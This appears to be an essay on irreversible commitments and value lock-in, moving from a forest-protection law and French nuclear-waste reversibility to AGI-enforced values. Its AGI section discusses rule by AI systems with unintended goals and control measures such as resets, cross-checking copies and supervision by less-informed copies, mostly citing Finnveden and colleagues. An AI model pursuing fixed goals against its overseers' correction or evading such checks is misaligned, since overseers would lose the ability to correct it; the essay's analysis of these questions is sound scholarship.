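Sometimes the irreversible step protects people. Used fuel from nuclear power stations stays dangerous for hundreds of thousands of years, and nobody can count on caretakers for that long. A sealed store deep underground needs none. But if engineers seal it too early, later people will find it very hard to correct a mistake or use a better method.

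A French law of 2006 requires any deep store for radioactive waste to stay reversible for at least a hundred years. In 2016 Parliament defined reversibility as the ability of successive generations either to continue building and filling the store in stages or to reconsider earlier choices. The national waste agency plans to build the store in clay about 500 metres below eastern France. Its staff must be able to take waste packages out while the store is reversible, and only a further act of Parliament can authorise final closure.

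The French plan makes changing course harder as people learn more. Its weak point is the last step, closing the store, because each parliament may prefer to leave that to the next one. If parliaments kept postponing the decision while maintenance budgets shrank, the store could be left open with nobody looking after it. For the forest, felling is irreversible and does the damage, so the founders would want it done in small stages, each requiring a new decision.

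### Whether a legislature can agree to bind itself

Even when everyone can see that a commitment would help, they may not be able to agree on one. Roessler, Shelegia and Strulovici (2016), in *Collective Commitment*, give an example that transfers easily to the forest. A legislature is considering a trial of limited felling, and there is an even chance that the trial will show that large-scale felling would pay. It has three equal groups:

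- The cautious gain 1 from limited felling and lose 2 from large-scale felling.
- The keen gain from either, and gain more from large-scale felling.
- The sawyers lose 2 from limited felling, because they pay for a road and get little timber, and gain 1 from large-scale felling.

If the trial succeeds, the keen and the sawyers will vote to expand it. The cautious therefore expect 0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 2 = −0.5 from a trial. The sawyers expect the same, because they gain 1 if the trial succeeds and lose 2 if it doesn't. Both groups vote against the trial, although limited felling would beat no felling in a vote by two groups to one.

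A binding promise never to expand does not solve this, because whichever plan is chosen, two of the three groups prefer another. The cautious and the keen prefer limited felling under such a promise to no felling. But the sawyers can offer the keen a trial with expansion if it succeeds, which both groups prefer to the promise. The cautious can then point out to the sawyers that they would both be better off with no felling, which brings the groups back to where they started.

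Roessler and colleagues prove that this problem is general. When simple majorities make every decision, including whether to commit, either no plan can beat what would have happened without a commitment, or the plans beat one another in a cycle. The same is true under other voting rules if the groups that could win a choice now are the groups that could win it later, a condition they call power consistency.

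A commitment can help when the condition fails. If the founders make a rule for people not yet born, the present legislature decides something that a later one would have decided differently, and nobody from the later one can make a counter-offer. So the founders may find it easier to agree on binding their successors than on binding themselves. But the paper also describes power consistency as a kind of fairness towards future generations, which suggests that agreement is easier partly because those generations are excluded from the negotiation.

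The groups may be able to break the circle more fairly and settle on a plan if they consider only plans that treat similar people alike, or if they choose before they know which group they will belong to. The founders, for example, could ask which rule they would accept if they did not know whether their grandchildren would be naturalists or sawyers.

### A choice for the forest law

Felling is permanent, but most of the members who passed the law wanted it only for water or visitors, and the founders may have wronged the people who used to live in the forest. The founders should therefore protect the trees from a hasty or narrow decision and leave everything else easy to change. They could do this by giving the parts of the law different degrees of protection.

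| Part of the law | What it takes to change it |
|---|---|
| The ban on felling old trees | 60 votes out of 100 in two successive legislatures |
| A limit on felling if the ban ends, of 0.5% of the original forest a year | A separate pair of votes, after felling has begun |
| Boundaries, pests, paths and wardens | A simple majority, with a review every twenty years |
| The right of former inhabitants and their descendants to return | A simple majority to grant it |

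Abolishing the voting rules should itself require more than a simple majority. If support starts at 60% and falls by half a point a year, opponents would take about forty years to reach 60%, compared with twenty to reach a simple majority. A higher threshold would delay them longer, but it would let a small minority overrule everyone else for decades and might encourage lukewarm voters to fell the forest while they still could.

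The limit on felling may be the most useful part. If the ban ended and later legislatures restored it after 25 years, loggers would have taken at most an eighth of the forest, whereas under an ordinary law they could have taken all of it. The limit also helps successors who want the timber, since they can start felling and see whether they miss the trees.

The ban should have no expiry date, because if a busy parliament let it lapse, the damage could be permanent. The twenty-year reviews would cover the rest, with the old rules continuing until the legislature agrees on new ones. The founders shouldn't try to make any clause unamendable, given how often countries replace whole constitutions. They also shouldn't give the land to a perpetual trust, because unelected people would then control the forest and any claim to live in it. A small fund for research and wardens, required to spend all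 its money within fifty years, would be more sensible.

The dam shows how these rules would work. Once the townspeople and the hoteliers no longer need the forest, 70 members want to fell it, more than the 60 required. But they have to vote twice, with an election in between, which gives the naturalists a few years to bargain. Under a simple majority, the naturalists needed the townspeople's votes. Now the hoteliers' 20 votes are enough, because that leaves only 50 for felling. If neither group will make a deal, the felling begins slowly, and the naturalists can keep trying to persuade people while most of the forest is still standing.

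These rules would not protect the forest if the public permanently stopped caring about it. Once 60 members had voted twice for felling and twice more to lift the limit, the founders would have no reasonable legal way left to stop them. If the founders wanted more certainty, they would have to influence what later people value.

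## Whether values could be fixed for good

The Egyptian pharaoh Akhenaten tried to stop his people worshipping any god but Aten. He named one of his monuments "Sturdy are the Monuments of the Sun Disc Forever", but after his death people slowly returned to the old gods and pulled down much of what he had built. Founders who wanted every later generation to love old forests would probably do no better, because they could not stop their successors from changing what schools taught.

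*AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022) suggests that Akhenaten might have succeeded if he had been able to enforce his wishes after he died. It argues that artificial general intelligence (AGI) could make such enforcement possible. It defines AGI as AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any human.

### What counts as fixing values

On their definition, global value lock-in happens at a certain time if powerful actors might end up adopting many different values before that time, but after it they all hold values from a much smaller set and it is very unlikely that any of them will adopt values from outside it. A permanent lock-in lasts until the civilisation ends, but the term also covers one that lasts for millions of years and greatly affects how good the future is.

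Values can therefore keep changing after a lock-in, as long as they stay within the smaller set. Suppose a future world government might protect wild places for ever, farm them all, or switch between the two every few centuries. If some event leaves only the third possibility, values are locked in even though they will keep changing.

Other writers define lock-in as a state that is almost impossible to change. Finnveden and colleagues avoid this definition because a ruler might be able to change a society's values but never want to. They admit that their own definition doesn't distinguish a ruler who rashly locks in a first idea from a society that is unlikely to change its mind because it has thought for so long, but would still listen to a new argument.

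### What has kept values changing

In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), MacAskill argues that values could stop changing even though they always have changed, just as a roulette ball moves unpredictably while the wheel spins but still comes to rest. He looks at why values have kept changing and how each cause might disappear.

| What has kept values changing | What might end it |
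|---|---|
| Leaders and generations die | People who don't age, or digital minds |
| Children don't fully inherit their parents' values | People who choose the values of the beings they create |
| People change their minds | People who alter their own minds to make a belief permanent |
| Institutions stray from their founders' aims | AGI that enforces a constitution |
| New technologies upset the existing order | A time when people have invented nearly everything |
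| Rivals conquer or outcompete one another | One dominant power, or weapons that strongly favour defenders |

Several of these changes could happen without anyone intending a lock-in. People would cure ageing because they want to live longer. Parents who could choose their children's values would probably choose ones that seemed decent at the time. In 1800, most parents with that power would have had children who believed that women should obey their husbands. MacAskill recalls Max Planck's suggestion that science advances when older scientists die and newcomers with better views replace them. If moral progress works similarly, a generation that designed its successors could end it, even without a dictator.

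Language models may already be making beliefs less varied. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025) proposes that the models learn people's beliefs, reinforce them by repeating them to users, and then learn from those users again. The paper reports what it calls the first real-world evidence of such a loop. But this evidence doesn't show that the effect is permanent, since people can retrain a model or stop using it.

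It is unclear how much difference an end to ageing would make. Finnveden and colleagues cite the economist Bryan Caplan, who argued that the replacement of old leaders was by far the biggest source of ideological change in the Soviet Union and communist China. They also cite Anders Sandberg, who found that without ageing the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer.

Rulers might not need all the technologies in the table at once. A government that was secure for ten years could use those years to secure the next twenty, and then the forty after that. MacAskill calls this "lock-in escape velocity". Suppose each period is twice as long as the last, and the government has a 95% chance of surviving each one. Its chance of surviving ten periods, or 10,230 years, is 0.95¹⁰, or 60%. If it faced the same 5% risk every ten years instead, the chance would be practically zero. But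 like the forest law, the government could last for ever only if the risk in each period also kept shrinking.

MacAskill thinks it fairly likely that such control over the future will become possible this century, and that some people will then try to use it. He expects the variance in the value of the future, a measure of how uncertain it is, to fall by about a third this century. He attributes most of that fall to causes other than human extinction or AI taking power from people. These are personal judgements, though his view that AGI is coming soon looks more plausible now than in 2025, because many forecasters have since moved their predicted dates earlier.

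### How an AI could keep to a goal

Suppose the founders had an AGI and asked it to protect the forest for a million years. Storing the goal would be the easiest part. A computer can keep several copies of a record and correct damage by majority vote. If each copy independently has a 1% chance of getting a particular piece wrong, a majority of three copies will be wrong about 0.03% of the time, and a majority of five about 0.001%. An earthquake could destroy every copy in one building, so the founders would spread the copies around the world.

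The founders could also store far more than the text of a law. They could spend years explaining to an AI what they meant by "old forest". If a later legislature tried to redefine the term, the wardens could start an original copy of the AI and ask it. MacAskill compares this to summoning the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to interpret the American constitution.

It is harder to be sure that the AI would try to do what the founders asked. Nobody yet knows how to reliably give advanced AI the goals its makers intend, a difficulty researchers call the alignment problem. Finnveden and colleagues think solving an easier version would be enough for lock-in, because the AI would not have to be more intelligent than people. A dominant institution could also check its AI with slow and expensive methods, since it could ban rivals that took shortcuts. If even this proved too hard, they think the likely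 result would be rule by AI systems with unintended goals rather than a return to ordinary human politics.

Even a well-made AI has to learn about a changing world, and learning might change its goals, as it sometimes does in people. Finnveden and colleagues suggest several precautions:

- Reset each AI often to a state that other AIs have thoroughly tested.
- Give several fresh copies the same facts in different orders, and see whether they reach the same decision.
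- Have copies that know less supervise copies that have learned more.
- Inspect the AIs' internal workings for signs of doubt about the original goal.

These precautions could work well against random drift, but they can't easily distinguish drift from moral learning. Suppose the founders drove people out of the forest, and their AI shares their low opinion of those people's claims. After a year of talking to the people's descendants, one copy of the AI recommends letting them return. To an original copy, this would look just like a warden losing its devotion to the wilderness, so the original might reset a copy that had learned something.

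If some argument kept unsettling the AIs, a cautious institution could make sure they never heard it. In the extreme, it could halt all progress in philosophy and technology. Even an incoherent set of values could last this way. Finnveden and colleagues hope that few institutions would do this. It is the most secure way to fix values, but it would also be very effective at preserving mistaken ones.

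The institution would also have to stay in power. Finnveden and colleagues imagine that it starts with overwhelming military and economic strength and then watches everyone else closely enough to stop them building a rival or a weapon of mass destruction. Natural disasters that threaten the whole planet are rare, and an AI civilisation could prepare for most of them.

They are most confident that a society on Earth could be stable for millions of years, because it could do so by stagnating. They also think it more likely than not that a society could stay stable for a trillion years, unless it met aliens. These claims are mainly about what is feasible, not whether anyone would do it.

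Moral realism could limit which values an institution can keep. If everyone who thinks hard enough about ethics reaches the same conclusions, an institution can keep different values only if it refuses to go on studying ethics. *Beyond Existential Risk* adds that rulers who expect a moral argument to change their minds could irrevocably commit their resources before they hear it.

### The long reflection and its paradox

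MacAskill and the philosopher Toby Ord have proposed that people should make the world safe from catastrophe, then work out what is valuable before making irreversible choices such as settling other star systems. They call this period the long reflection. Ord suggested that it might last for centuries or more, and MacAskill once suggested perhaps a million years. MacAskill (2026) later wrote in *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?* that it might not take very long, because AI could do an enormous amount of thinking in a short time.

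A long debate gives people many chances to end it. Suppose there is a 0.1% chance each year that some group fixes its own values for good. The chance that this happens within a thousand years is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. Openness is a reversible commitment that an irreversible act, a permanent lock-in, could end, so an open society is in much the same position as the founders' forest.

MacAskill therefore thinks that people must fix some institutions and ideas to prevent values in general from being fixed, which he calls the lock-in paradox. Persson and Savulescu (2024), in *On the prospects of longtermism*, treat the paradox as a problem about tolerance. A society that fixes tolerance as a value has to put up with groups that oppose tolerance, and one of those groups may win.

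People can fix a way of making decisions without fixing the decisions themselves, so the paradox isn't a contradiction. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that an institution could resist every source of change except a few that its makers endorse, such as voting or moral reflection. But somebody has to decide what the fixed rule forbids. For example, they must decide whether parents may choose to have children who love wild places, and either answer depends on values that later people may reject. If nobody can ever revise the answer, the rule fixes some of those values as well as a procedure.

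### Hanson's objections

Hanson (2021) opposes the long reflection in a post titled *‘Long reflection’ is crazy bad idea*. According to the excerpts in *Robin Hanson on the Long Reflection*, he argues that many small choices add up, within a few decades, to changes that people could reverse only with enormous difficulty. Preventing all such changes for centuries would take much stronger control than preventing nuclear war or pandemics, and would amount to a world government. People would get used to a static world and come to think it ideal. If a small group could veto any proposal to end the reflection, it might never end.

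A veto could make the reflection last much longer. Suppose ten blocs of countries must all agree before it can end. If each has an even chance of agreeing in any given century, independently of the others, all ten will agree in only about one century in a thousand. Each bloc may also become less likely to agree as its people grow used to the arrangement.

One commenter under the excerpts replies that a long reflection could allow changes that are merely hard to reverse, and forbid only those that are irreversible even in principle. Another comment objects that hardly anything short of extinction is irreversible if people will pay enough. No amount of money would restore a five-hundred-year-old tree within a lifetime, though the objection may hold for laws and cities. The narrower rule therefore seems workable, and would require less control than Hanson fears, though people would still argue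 about what it covers. A different commenter argues that people will probably have to make their main decisions about AGI well before they could learn anything from a reflection lasting centuries.

Hanson returned to the subject in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, a 2022 review of *What We Owe the Future*. He argues that immortality wouldn't make values stable. Firms, cities and nations can outlive all their members, but their values often change greatly. Software doesn't age as people do, but it also changes and eventually stops working.

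The long panel surveys give his view some support. They found an average change of about 0.07 standard deviations per decade. At that pace, an immortal person would move about 7 standard deviations in a thousand years if every change went in the same direction, or typically about 0.7 if each decade's change went in a random direction. Nobody knows whether people would still change this much at the age of nine hundred, but values could drift a lot even if nobody died.

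Firms and nations, however, are made up of people who retire, die and want things besides the organisation's success. An institution run by AIs could keep resetting its members to their original state. Hanson doubts that an AI's values would stay fully separate from everything else it learns. Finnveden and colleagues share that doubt, which is why they suggest resets and supervision. Hanson's examples show that a long life isn't enough to keep values fixed, but they don't show that these precautions would fail.

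In the same review, Hanson argues that MacAskill must be assuming that some power takes over the world and imposes its values everywhere. The only route to this he can find in the book is a single AI that rapidly outgrows everyone else, which he thinks unlikely. MacAskill's later essay for Forethought depends less on that scenario. It suggests that one country or alliance might pull far ahead of the rest, or that rival countries might agree to a treaty and build AIs to enforce it. Either could happen without a sudden takeover by one AI.

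Hanson's warning about central power is harder to answer. MacAskill wants to stop the most aggressive ideologies from winning, and suggests international rules to prevent any country from becoming too populous. Hanson replies that an authority strong enough to limit competition and protect debate could also impose its own values. He expects values to converge much faster under such an authority than under competition. The authority would need many of a dictator's tools, including surveillance and overwhelming force, so a single bad succession could turn it into the kind of dictatorship it was meant to prevent.

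Hanson doesn't necessarily want to preserve present values. His *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?* (2025) responds to a book which argues that advanced AI will want strange things and kill everyone. He thinks the argument proves too much, because it would apply to any descendants whose values changed, including human ones, and culture changes people's values quickly. This is a good reply to someone who objects to all change, but the founders may reasonably fear some changes much more than others. So does Hanson, who has warned about cultural drift.

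### Whether anyone would fix concern for the far future

Persson and Savulescu think that if people do fix some values, concern for distant generations is unlikely to be among them, though the founders might hope for it. They argue that longtermism, the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority, could become fixed across the world only if it first became a leading ideal everywhere. But most people care far more about themselves, those close to them and the near future than about people they will never meet. MacAskill himself took a long time to accept longtermism, so they don't expect less motivated people to accept it easily.

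Persson and Savulescu think this partiality is dangerous because harming people is easier than helping them. A driver could kill many people by ploughing into a crowd, but couldn't save as many on an ordinary day. People who pursue small benefits for their own families and countries may therefore do great harm to others as a side effect. Persson and Savulescu conclude that humanity needs moral enhancement, possibly including biological changes that would make people less partial.

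Their argument seems right about the general public, but lock-in depends on what powerful actors value. A small group with enough power could lock in an ideal that most people had never accepted. People with partial values would also have more reason to care about the far future if they expected to live in it. MacAskill points out that rulers who could live indefinitely would want to secure their position from self-interest alone. Securing it would do little to protect the forest unless they also cared about the forest.

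Until moral enhancement works, biased people would have to decide what counts as an improvement and whom to improve. If the changes were permanent, moral enhancement would itself lock values in.

### Values that drift and values that nobody can correct

Two people who agree about everything AI will make possible may still disagree about whether to fix values now, only because they expect later people to use their freedom differently. Suppose that in each century, a society with good values has a 10% chance of losing them and a society with bad values has a 10% chance of recovering good ones. In the long run, a society left free will have good values half the time. If its founders are 60% sure that their own values are good, fixing them gives better odds. But if the chance of recovery is 30%, a free society will have good values 75% of the time, and the founders should leave it free.

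The case for fixing values depends on present values being more likely to be right than those a free society would hold over the long term. Someone who judges only by present values assumes this without argument, because they count every departure as a loss. Anyone who admits that present values may be wrong has to defend the claim, and the history of slavery and eugenics makes that difficult.

The case for openness assumes that people will correct moral errors more often than they make new ones, and that they won't destroy too much in the meantime. A society that has good values 75% of the time could still fell every old forest during the other 25%. But this is a reason to protect the forests rather than to fix everyone's values permanently.

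Some replies to MacAskill's 2026 essay cast doubt on the first of these assumptions. MacAskill hopes for public deliberation in which better arguments win over time. Wei Dai answered that people disagree strongly about which arguments are better, and that most of them lack the ability or the philosophical tradition to reflect well. Dai thinks a solution may require a method of reflection so convincing that everyone eventually accepts it. David Mathers asked why people who are bad at describing a perfect society should be better at describing one that would lead to it.

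The essay gives a partial answer to Mathers. Adventurers lost in the wilderness may know to climb to higher ground even if they don't know where they will go next. Similarly, people with very different aims can agree that peace and scientific knowledge would help. Dai's objection is more serious, because the adventurers would still have to agree about what they saw from the top. But the objection doesn't support fixing values now, because if people are bad at moral reflection, their present values came from bad reflection too.

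Founders who wait can still fix their values later, but someone else may act first. Suppose waiting a century would raise the founders' chance of fixing the right values from 60% to 80%. If there is a 20% chance that another group will fix bad values in the meantime, waiting gives the founders a 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% chance, which is still better than acting now. If the chance of being preempted is 30%, waiting gives them only 56%, which is worse than acting now.

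Every group can make the same calculation, and each group that hurries gives the others more reason to hurry. MacAskill notes that leaving values open can seem reckless to anyone who imagines fascists taking over later, and that fascists could say the same about liberal democracy. An agreement to wait would help every group. *Beyond Existential Risk* suggests a temporary ban on settling space or acquiring resources there, and a requirement that countries renew major treaties. Such an agreement needs enough enforcement to stop cheating, but a limited ban with an end date requires much less central power than a period of reflection that might last for thousands of years.

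The founders have no good reason to go further than this to protect a forest. If they designed a society to love the wilderness exactly as they did, its members would also disregard the people the founders had driven out, and would never want to let those people's descendants return.
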